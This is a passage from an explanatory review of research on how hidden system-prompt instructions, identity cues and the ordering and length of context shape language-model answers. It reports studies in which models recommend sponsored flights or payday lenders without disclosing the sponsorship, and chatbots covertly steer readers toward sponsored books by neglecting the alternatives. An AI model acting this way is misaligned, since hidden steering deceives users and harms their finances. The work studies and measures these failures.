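In a second experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and in 65 percent of those cases, on average, the models did not make the sponsorship clear. The table compares five models, with figures averaged across the types of user and prompt.

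| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship when raising a sponsored alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude favoured the sponsor least often of these five models but almost never told the user about the sponsorship, so evidently a model can favour a sponsor less without being more open about it. WhatsApp told its chatbot what to leave out, but these models left out the sponsorship even though their system prompts didn't ask them to. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, so a customer who checked those details would have found nothing wrong.

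The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well-off (64.1 percent of the time) than to those who seemed poorer (48.6 percent). In some cases, adding an instruction to act only in the customer's interest led the models to recommend the sponsored flight more often. Even with that instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90 percent of the time.

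In a third experiment, the researchers described a user in serious financial trouble and told the model to promote payday lenders (which offer very expensive short-term loans) when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested them in at most 1 percent of replies, while the other nine models in the researchers' chart did so in at least 60 percent.

### How firm the figures are

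*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0 percent. The basic finding therefore holds for a largely new set of models, though the exact rates depend on the method of measurement.

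Both teams used a language model as a judge to classify thousands of replies. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three judges, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47, 65 or 71 percent, depending on the judge. Estimates of concealed sponsorship ranged from 5 to 34 percent of all replies. In an early version of the test, the judge could also read the model's private reasoning, which a user would not have seen. The judge counted the word "sponsoring" there as informing the user, which cut the measured rate of concealment to 3 percent.

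The payday loan results need similar caution. The repeat study found promotion in 958 of 1,000 replies from the open models and in all 200 from OpenAI's, but a program counted these by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so it would also count a reply that warned against such loans. The researchers put this error below 2 percent after reading 30 replies, which is too few to establish a rate that low.

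The study also tested sentences that a user could add to the question. In the most effective one, the user asked for a neutral comparison table first and then for the cheapest acceptable flight. This cut sponsored recommendations to 1.0 percent among the open models and to zero among OpenAI's. Despite the study's title, the table may not explain the drop, because the user also told the model to choose by price. A request to disregard any instruction favouring sponsored airlines, with no mention of price, still cut the rate to 3.7 percent among the open models. That request is easy to add, but a customer has to suspect the hidden instruction before thinking of it.

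### What happens to people's choices

These studies used simulated customers, but Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied real people in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading models.

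Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and which. The detection score is the share of each participant's guesses that were right, averaged across participants, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
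| Chatbot with sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The second and third rows best isolate the instruction's effect, because the interface was the same in both. Telling the model to promote the sponsored books raised their share of choices by 34 percentage points. The warning and labels made detection more likely, but the drop in sponsored choices was too small to distinguish from chance. Telling the model to hide its intent made it less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books far more often than with neutral descriptions.

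The models seem to have persuaded people largely through what they held back about the other books. In the openly promotional version without labels, they wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an alternative. Participants were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the model attached caveats to the others or gave them flat, perfunctory descriptions. Salvi and colleagues compare this to "selective neglect". The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the link between those tactics and participants' choices may not be causal.

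Participants whose chatbot had promoted sponsored books were about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. Once they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points. The software picked sponsored books at random, so many were probably decent choices. The experiment does not show how people would fare if a chatbot promoted an expensive product or a bad loan.

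The companies that run the large assistants do not openly sell space inside the assistants' answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that some ChatGPT users see advertisements below its responses, and that Anthropic promises to keep Claude free of advertising. It found no publicly documented product that discloses an open auction for sponsored text within an answer. But a shop or booking website can, without any auction, add a sentence like the ones in these experiments to its own chatbot's system prompt, and its customers would ordinarily have no way to read it.

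## The same fact placed in the system prompt or in the user's message

A shop or booking website can also use its system prompt to tell the chatbot something about the customer, such as her religion or an illness. The customer could have typed the same fact herself. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested whether it matters where the fact appears. (Two of the team later co-wrote *Who Controls the Conversation?*)

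The study tested six commercial models, a flagship and a cheaper one from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It used 50 labels to describe users, such as "Buddhism" and "Union Leader", in six categories based mainly on the types of sensitive personal data that the GDPR gives special protection.

Each task came in five versions. One gave no information about the user. In two others, the system prompt either named the user's group, starting with "You are talking to", or hinted at it through tastes and habits. In the last two, the user message did the same, starting with "I am". The hints were not always subtle. For example, the implied Christian user likes choir performances, volunteers in church-led community services and celebrates Christmas.

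### How much a description depends on the audience

The first experiment looked for representational bias, meaning output that reflects or reinforces stereotypes about a group. The researchers told the model which group the user belonged to, then asked for 200 words about each of the 50 groups. With 50 audiences and 50 groups to describe, each model was asked for 2,500 descriptions per placement. A separate program scored how negative each description sounded, from 0 to 1.

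Write *s*ᵢⱼ for the score when the model describes group *j* to audience *i*. The bias for group *j* is the gap between the harshest and the mildest description of it:

$$B_j = \max_i s_{i,j} - \min_i s_{i,j}$$

The researchers averaged this gap over all the described groups, once for each placement, and subtracted the user-message average from the system-prompt average.

Suppose a model describes centrists to three audiences. If the system prompt names the audience and the scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the gap is 0.5. If the user message names the audience and the scores are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the gap is 0.1, so the difference between placements is 0.4. The gap measures only how much the description varies with the audience, so a model that insulted centrists equally to everyone would have a gap of zero.

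### How far a ranking moves

The second experiment examined allocative bias, which arises when a model's answers lead to some groups getting less of a resource than others. The researchers wrote 40 scenarios in eight areas, including healthcare, education and legal rights. In each scenario, the model ranked four cases by priority. In the organ transplant scenario, one patient is in critical need, another is an excellent match for the organ, a third has waited longest, and a fourth has little support for care afterwards. The baseline was the model's ranking when it had no information about the user.

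To compare two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's τ (tau), which checks every pair of cases. If *n*_c pairs are in the same order in both rankings and *n*_d pairs are in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n_c + n_d}$$

The full formula has extra terms for ties, which a strict ranking doesn't contain. Identical rankings score 1 and exactly reversed ones score −1.

In an invented example, a model's baseline ranking of four cases is A, B, C, D. With the user's religion in the system prompt, the ranking becomes B, A, C, D. Only one of the six pairs has changed order, so τ against the baseline is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With the same fact in the user message instead, the ranking becomes A, B, D, C, and τ against the baseline is again 0.67. But the two new rankings order two pairs differently, so τ between them is only (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Neumann and colleagues also compared the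 two placements directly, because two placements can move the ranking equally far from the baseline while changing different decisions.

### Results by model

The table shows the difference in the first measure. A positive number means descriptions varied more with the audience when the system prompt contained the information.

| Model | Group named | Group hinted at |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 | 0.166 |
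| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 | 0.109 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 | Reversed |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 | −0.041 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.003 | 0.068 |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, naming the group in the system prompt rather than in the user's message widened the average gap between the harshest and mildest descriptions by about a third of the scale. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality". For a nationalist, it wrote that centrists often "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When the users identified themselves, both got similar, neutral descriptions of centrists.

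The paper concludes that system prompts consistently produce more bias than user messages and that the difference grows with model size. The first claim is a little too strong, since GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference when the group was named, and two models showed the reverse pattern when it was only hinted at. The second claim rests on three pairs of models. The flagship in each pair showed the larger difference when the group was named, but OpenAI's flagship did not when the group was only hinted at. The company also seems to matter, because Anthropic's cheaper model showed a larger difference than the flagships of Google and OpenAI.

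The results for rankings were less consistent. When the researchers named the group, the system prompt moved rankings further from the baseline than the user message did in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they used hints, the three cheaper models showed the same tendency more weakly, but in the three flagships the user message moved rankings further. Compared directly, the two placements produced somewhat different rankings in all six models. The paper is inconsistent about how this difference relates to model size, since its text reports more disagreement between placements in larger models and a chart caption reports more in smaller ones.

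Some of these shifts may be chance. The researchers collected one baseline ranking per scenario, and they set the model to pick its most likely token each time, which doesn't remove all variation. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) used the same setting and reran identical prompts on questions that the model got right only some of the time. About 5 percent of the correct answers became wrong on the rerun. A control with an irrelevant fact about the user, such as the colour of her coat, would have shown how much rankings move when nothing important changes.

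### The extra instruction in the system prompt

The wording also differed between the two placements. The system prompt named the group and then told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". The user message said only "I am" and the name of the group. The experiment therefore changed both where the fact appeared and what the model was supposed to do with it.

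This seriously weakens the claim about placement. A model asked to stay true to a socialist's identity could reasonably take this as a request to write from a socialist's point of view, and such a request might produce the same hostile remarks about centrists anywhere in the context. The overall scores also fit this explanation. With the system prompt, they depended heavily on who was being addressed, whereas with the user message they depended mainly on which group the model was describing.

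Some models took on the user's identity. A few replies, mostly from the smaller Claude and Gemini models, began with phrases like "As someone living with a chronic condition, I understand". In the transplant scenario, when the system prompt said the user was Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated Black American speech and ranked the cases A, C, B, D. When the user message contained the same identity, it wrote in standard English and ranked them A, B, C, D. The phrase "this identity" doesn't make clear whether the model should adapt its answer to the user or impersonate them.

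Neumann and colleagues tested only two versions: the fact with the instruction in the system prompt, and the fact alone in the user message. Either the placement or the instruction could therefore explain the larger effect in the system prompt. Testing the fact with and without the instruction in both places would separate these explanations. If the fact alone still had a larger effect in the system prompt, placement would be the likely cause.

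The results still matter for hidden context, because an operator could easily write both sentences. A service for church members might tell its chatbot who the users are and ask it to respect their identity. Its users could then get slanted descriptions of other people without asking for them. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) later found that the framing in the system prompt accounted for 88 to 96 percent of the variation in answers on four political scales, and the choice of model for less than 3 percent. The framing's share is high partly because the researchers chose framings from across the political spectrum. They did not compare system prompts with user messages.

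### From scores to harm

Negative sentiment is a rough guide to harm. An accurate account of a chronic illness may sound negative because it mentions pain, while a flattering stereotype sounds positive. When the system prompt included the fact that the user was Christian, Claude 3.5 Haiku described heterosexuality as "part of God's design for human relationships". A sentiment score could easily miss this clear change of viewpoint. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that sentiment programs have their own biases and argue that comparing conditions reduces the problem. This works only if the errors are similar in both conditions, which is doubtful when one condition also changes the model's dialect or point of view.

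The ranking experiment tests the harm it is meant to represent less directly. The label described the user asking for the ranking, and the researchers kept the four cases free of demographic details. A change in the order therefore shows that the advice depends on who asks for it, but not that a Black patient is less likely to get an organ. The paper's discussion refers to decisions "about these groups", but testing those would require varying the patients' identities.

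The prompts were also artificial. GPT-4o, one of the tested models, helped to write the hints and scenarios, which the researchers then reviewed by hand. Few people begin a request by saying that they are cisgender or a non-unionized worker. Real services might infer such facts from a name, a way of writing or a profile built from past chats. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and found that the choice of cue could change the conclusion about bias. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also found that results varied with the cue. Results based on "I am" statements and lists of hobbies may therefore be a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when it infers the same identity from a name.

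### Whether trained priority explains the difference

A model trained to follow the instruction hierarchy might also give more weight to a fact in the system prompt. It could treat "You are talking to a socialist" as a sign that the operator wants answers tailored to socialists, but treat "I am a socialist" in the user's message as background. This would fit the larger differences in flagship models if those models follow system prompts more closely.

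The experiment cannot show that this happened. Nothing in the user messages conflicted with the system prompt, so the models never had to use their trained order of priority to choose between them. Flagship models may also have been better at following the extra instruction. The researchers had no access to the models' internals or training, and they say they could not explain why sensitivity varied with size. A direct test would compare versions of one model with and without the priority training, using identical wording in the system prompt and the user message.

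*Position, Role or Label?* provides some evidence that such training can matter, though it tested competing instructions, not facts about a user. The researchers sent the same instruction either as an operator's message or as a user message labelled as the operator's policy. OpenAI had trained its gpt-oss models to prioritize operators' messages over users'. When the instruction came last, and counting only replies that obeyed one of the competing instructions, these models followed it about 88 percent of the time as an operator's message and 54 to 63 percent of the time as a labelled user message.

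The advantage did not extend to every task or model. When the line came first and the task was to call a tool or write a file, all 14 models in the study followed it less often in the system or operator's message than in a labelled user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. This may be partly because the software puts tool descriptions next to the operator's text. But Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models followed the system version less often even on average across all types of task.

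### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

All six models in *Position is Power* date from 2024, and companies have since replaced them several times. No one seems to have repeated the experiment exactly on newer models. In related experiments, placement mattered for some tasks, but the results don't support a general rule that the system prompt has the stronger effect.

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) studied image generators in which a language model first interprets the user's request. Removing the default system prompt substantially reduced the demographic terms that the language model added to neutral requests, so a system prompt can increase representational bias even when it contains nothing about the user. The experiment did not test the effect of moving the prompt's text into the user's message.

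Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays while following up to 160 rules, such as banned words and a fixed closing sentence, and placed the same rules in either the system prompt or the user message. With 160 rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 6.6 percentage points more of them when they were in the user message, and one Qwen model followed 5.1 points more. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed 8.7 points fewer when they were in the user message, and another Qwen model followed 1.8 points fewer. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no detectable difference. An operator who tested only one of these models could therefore choose the wrong placement for another.

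*SCOPE* (2025) gave an AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, guidelines for the GAIA benchmark. The agent solved 46 percent of the tasks with the guidelines in the system prompt and 41 percent with them in the user message, though it made fewer errors along the way with the user message. The researchers suspect that it followed the guidelines too strictly when they were in the user message and stopped too early. If so, the guidelines influenced the model more in the user message than in the system prompt, the reverse of what *Position is Power* reports for descriptions of people.

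The most tightly controlled comparison, by Ni, used exam questions that Qwen3.5-27B almost always answered correctly. Ni added a note recommending a wrong option, either at the end of the system prompt or at the start of the user message, so that the wording was the same and the position practically the same. The note caused 3.4 percentage points fewer errors in the system prompt than in the user message, or 5.6 points fewer when a false argument accompanied it. Moving the note within the user message, from before the question to after the answer options, changed the error rate by 8 points without the argument and 27 points with it.

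## How the order of the material changes the answer

As Ni found with the misleading note, the effect of the same words can depend on where they appear. The software that assembles a request has to put everything in some order, which the person reading the answer rarely sees. A shop's chatbot might receive four sample answers to imitate, a list of three heaters to choose from and ten pages from manuals. Reordering the items in any of these groups could change the answer.

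### Examples and their formatting

Operators often include a few solved examples in a prompt to show the model what to do. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested whether the order of these examples matters. They gave OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four short film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by a new review to label. They tried all 24 possible orders of the four examples.

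Some orders produced over 85 percent accuracy and others about 50 percent, no better than guessing. With most of the bad orders, the model heavily favoured one label regardless of the review. An order that worked well for one model could work badly for another. One order scored 88.7 percent with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6 percent with the next size down. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy varied much less on film reviews, but it still varied considerably on a second task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

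Even punctuation can change how well a model performs. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only details such as capital letters, colons, spacing and numbering style. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Changing the format could also change which of two models did better. When one LLaMA-2 model led another by at least two points, switching to a different format put the other ahead by at least two points about 14 percent of the time.

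Newer models seem to vary less with order. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 small and medium-sized open models and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Accuracy varied by a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 2.0 points when the examples were reordered and about 2.3 points when they were replaced with different ones. A standard deviation of 2.0 suggests a gap of roughly six points between the best and worst of ten orders, compared with more than 35 in the 2021 experiment, though the tasks differ. GPT-5-nano was slightly more sensitive to order than average, and the study included no full-size commercial models.

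An operator can look for a good order by testing several on a few hundred questions with known answers. But the order that worked best on one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another set.

### Answer options

When a model chooses from a list, an option's position may affect the choice as well as its content. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave eight models about 14,000 multiple-choice questions four times, first with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, and so on. A model unaffected by order would have scored the same each time. The table shows the gap between scores at the best and worst positions, in percentage points, for four of the models. The last two columns come from smaller samples of translated questions.

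| Model | English, immediate answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step | Arabic, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

In English, the effect was generally smaller in larger models and in models that reasoned before answering. But GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, so an operator can't rely on a test in English alone. Adding five sample questions also raised the smallest model's gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points when it answered immediately. The study describes models that write long reasoning as almost immune, but in this test it ran only two DeepSeek models in that mode.

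*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) found that the effect of order grows with the number of options and accumulates when a model makes several choices in a row. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) studied models that pick an option without writing any reasoning, and found that order mostly affects which of the few options the model already ranks highest gets picked. Order also changes the answer more often when the model is unsure. Listing an obviously unsuitable heater first would therefore rarely make the model choose it, but order could determine which of two good heaters it picks.

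### Comparing two texts in both orders

Researchers and companies often use a language model as a judge of which of two texts is better. Suppose such a judge compares texts A and B 200 times. It picks A in 70 of the 100 trials in which A comes first, and in 45 of the 100 in which A comes second. Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for these two rates. Then

$$\text{position effect} = p_1 - p_2 = 0.70 - 0.45 = 0.25$$

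$$\text{average preference for A} = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2} = \frac{0.70 + 0.45}{2} = 0.575$$

The position effect is 25 percentage points, and the average preference for A is 57.5 percent. A tester who always put A first would conclude that A is much better, while one who always put it second would conclude that B is slightly better. Averaging the two orders puts each text first equally often, so if coming first adds 12.5 points to A's chances and coming second takes away 12.5, the two effects cancel and leave 57.5 percent.

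The average is imprecise, since with 100 trials in each order the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 64 percent. Averaging also doesn't correct other biases, such as a preference for long texts. If a judge always picked the first text, the average would be exactly 50 percent, whichever text was better.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this effect in 21 judges, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off. They recorded how far the first text's share of wins was from 50 percent, which is half the position effect if every comparison has a winner. The figure was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The invented judge would also score 12.5. Repeating a comparison in the same order wouldn't have exposed the problem, because Qwen 3 8B, which had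 the largest bias, almost always gave the same verdict when the researchers repeated a comparison.

Low bias on one task does not guarantee low bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points in that study, where it compared chatbot replies. *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare summaries and classed 908 of its pairs of verdicts as biased. Haiku picked whichever summary came second both times in 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first both times in only one.

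The layout of the prompt can change which position a judge model favours. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, after making the summaries nearly equal in length. Swapping the two summaries reversed between 24 and 53 percent of verdicts, depending on the judge and layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Among its reversed verdicts, DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the first summary 52 times as often as the second when the article came first, and the second 3.6 times as often as the first when the article came last. A fixed correction for a preference for the first summary would therefore fail if the prompt were rearranged.

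These researchers also let the judge call two summaries equally good and asked it to reflect on each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes reduced disagreements between the judge's verdicts in the two orders by 44 to 65 percent. Part of that reduction comes from the judge declining to pick a winner, which is reasonable when the summaries are almost equally good.

With more than two options, trying every order soon becomes impractical. Four options have 24 possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Rotating the list until each option has occupied each place once takes only as many runs as there are options. *Maya a1* (2026) examined how many random orders a tester needs to catch unstable answers from a specialised decision model. On questions with five options, testing two orders revealed 56 percent of the unstable answers, and testing four revealed 92 percent. The unstable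 answers had an average accuracy of 41.6 percent, against 78.6 percent for the stable ones. But a stable answer can still be wrong, since a model may pick the same wrong heater every time. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found that methods which made models less sensitive to order did not always make them more accurate.

### One passage among many

A chatbot that answers from retrieved documents may receive the useful passage at the start, in the middle or at the end, depending on how the search ranks it. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether the position affects the answer, using 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, they assembled up to 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages that a search system rated most relevant among those without the answer. They then varied the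 position of the useful passage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages.

| Model | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when the useful passage moved from first place to tenth. That was below the 56.1 percent it scored from memory, with no passages. Claude-1.3's accuracy varied by only about four points, so even in 2023 the size of the effect depended heavily on the model.

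The dip in the middle is not universal either. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on longer texts and found that they generally did best with material near the end, and often did better with material in the middle than at the start.

The effect has become small in recent models on simple lookups. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* repeated the test with 20 passages and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, and chance may account for much of it. The gap was larger for the small Qwen3-1.7B, at 6.8 points, and for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic, at 6.2. This test was easier than the original because the other passages were chosen at random. That is unlikely to fully explain the smaller effect, since Liu and colleagues also tried random passages and still found that position mattered.

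Harder material can make position matter again. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed the question itself, a school mathematics problem, either in the middle or at the end of about 8,000 tokens of other text. When that text consisted of similar problems with worked solutions, four recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, scored at most eight points lower with the question in the middle than at the end. When the solutions were left out, they scored between 20 and 56 points lower. With only 50 problems per condition, the exact figures are uncertain, but drops of this size are unlikely to be chance.

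Repeating the problem at the end brought accuracy back to within four points of its usual level, so the models could solve the problem but may have failed to identify which one to answer. When the problem was in the middle, 76 percent of the wrong answers from five older models matched the solution to a neighbouring problem. A user who pastes in a page of questions and wants only one answered could avoid some of these errors by repeating that question at the end.

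### Proposed causes

Researchers have proposed three main causes of order effects: how models use attention, how they represent position, and what data they were trained on. Attention is the calculation that determines how much a model draws on each token when processing another. Most chatbots' models can draw only on earlier tokens, so if the question comes last, the model can't use it when processing the passages.

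Liu and colleagues tested this idea by placing the question both before and after the material. When the task was to look up one code among 300 pairs of codes, this raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo from 45.6 percent in the worst position to 100 percent. It made little difference on the Wikipedia questions. They also tested Flan-UL2, which can use both earlier and later tokens when it processes each token of the input. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with position, as long as the text was no longer than the texts it had seen in training. Attention in one direction therefore probably contributes to the effect, but it can't be the only cause.

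*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that the structure of language models gives the middle of a text less influence on the output even before training. Measurements on a small Qwen model found the same pattern throughout the first 100 steps of training. That is a tiny part of a full training run, and GPT-5.2's small gap suggests that later training can largely overcome any disadvantage the structure creates.

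The evidence on position encoding, which is how a model represents each token's position, is weaker. MPT-30B-Instruct uses ALiBi, which reduces attention to distant tokens, and did best when the useful passage came last, nearest the question. LongChat-13B uses rotary encoding, another common method, and did best when the passage came first. This fits the idea that encoding matters, but the two models also differ in size and training, so a proper test would change only the encoding.

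Training data could also affect which parts of a text a model uses most. Examples used to train models to follow instructions often put the instruction first, which might lead a model to give more weight to the start. But MPT-30B was less accurate when the answer was in the middle even before this training, and the training reduced the gap between its best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to about 4. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained a model on questions whose answers could be anywhere in a long text, and this greatly reduced the drop in accuracy for answers in the middle. That improvement doesn't establish what caused the drop.

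### Whether crude scoring explains the results

Some apparent sensitivity may come from how researchers mark the answers. A program that accepts only "(B)" will reject "the second heater" even when both mean the same thing. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such errors account for much of the reported effect of prompt wording. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 paraphrased versions of each prompt.

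Their most striking result concerns Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions. When the researchers scored the model by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared its written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

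This objection is serious for the formatting experiments. Sclar and colleagues mainly used probability scoring, and the gaps between formats were even larger when they required an exact match instead. Some of their 76-point gap may therefore come from the scoring, but how much is unknown because Hua and colleagues used different tasks and mostly newer models.

The objection is weaker for order effects, which the study did not test. Reordering examples, options or passages leaves the required form of the answer unchanged, so a crude program could produce these effects only by making more mistakes with one order than with another. When Lu and colleagues corrected for the model's general lean towards one label, accuracy rose, but large differences between orders remained. The comparisons of summaries avoid the problem because they need no list of correct answers. A judge that picks whichever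 summary comes first gives contradictory verdicts when the order is reversed, and reading those verdicts more carefully would not remove the contradiction.

Average scores can also stay almost steady while individual answers change, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 300 questions under all 12 versions of the prompt. For 27 percent of the questions, the answer was right under some wordings and wrong under others. A customer who asks a single question about a heater may therefore get a wrong answer where another wording would have produced a right one.

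## How long contexts and long conversations change the answer

A customer who has chatted with a model about heaters for an hour may get a worse answer than someone who asks the same question in a new conversation. The longer context contains more irrelevant text. The customer may also have given her requirements a few at a time, so that the model replied before it had them all. The software may also have removed or added text without her knowledge. These causes are hard to tell apart in a real conversation, so researchers have tried to test them separately.

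### Adding text without changing the question

Extra text can lower a model's accuracy even when the model can find every fact it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put up to about 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the facts in a problem and the question. The problems involved school mathematics, general knowledge, programming, and adding three numbers from a list of 50. In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word, to check that it could still find them.

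The small model Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2 percent lower than without the essays. To test whether the essays were distracting it, the researchers replaced them with blank spaces, and then blocked the model from drawing on the filler at all. The model could then use only the facts and the question, which were 30,000 tokens apart, but its accuracy still fell from 97 to 47 percent on addition problems and from 86.1 to 66.5 percent on school mathematics. Distraction can't explain this drop, and the researchers link it to training, which may give a model uneven practice with different positions in a text.

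Larger commercial models did better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost nothing on the additions and 7 points on school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the mathematics. The paper also reports that Claude fell by 67.6 points on general knowledge, to 14.6 percent. Guessing among the four options would score about 25 percent, so Claude probably often failed to give a usable answer. Claude's results are also identical on two of the four tasks, which looks like a copying error, so they deserve little weight.

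Models have more trouble finding a fact in a long text when the question and the fact are worded differently. In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) put one sentence into longer and longer stretches of book text and kept the question the same. In one example, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the model has to name the character who has been to Helsinki, which requires connecting the museum with the city. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half their short-text scores, while GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3 to 69.7 percent.

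Chat histories can be longer still. For *Context Rot*, a report published by the software company Chroma in July 2025, Hong, Troynikov and Huber asked models 306 questions about a user's past conversations with a chatbot. The models received either the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens (roughly the length of a novel), or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All of them did better with the short version. One answer from Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly stated that the history did not include the dates needed, an error that a user could easily mistake for justified caution.

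Chroma works on retrieval, so it has a commercial interest in showing that selecting text beats supplying all of it. Some of the full histories also contained passages that only seemed relevant, so the comparison didn't test length alone. A more controlled test by Hong and colleagues showed that the content of the extra text matters as well as the amount. They kept the question and the fact to be found the same and varied the filler. Adding a single misleading sentence lowered accuracy. The 18 models also found the fact more easily when the filler's sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays.

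All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Newer models already do better on simple lookups when the position of a passage changes, and they may also do better at the same context lengths.

### One request spread over several messages

People often start with a vague request and add details as they go. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this hurts models' answers by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one of the original instructions, a school math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long he needs to get 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

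In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting in later messages. If the model answers before the user mentions the melting, its answer will probably be three hours.

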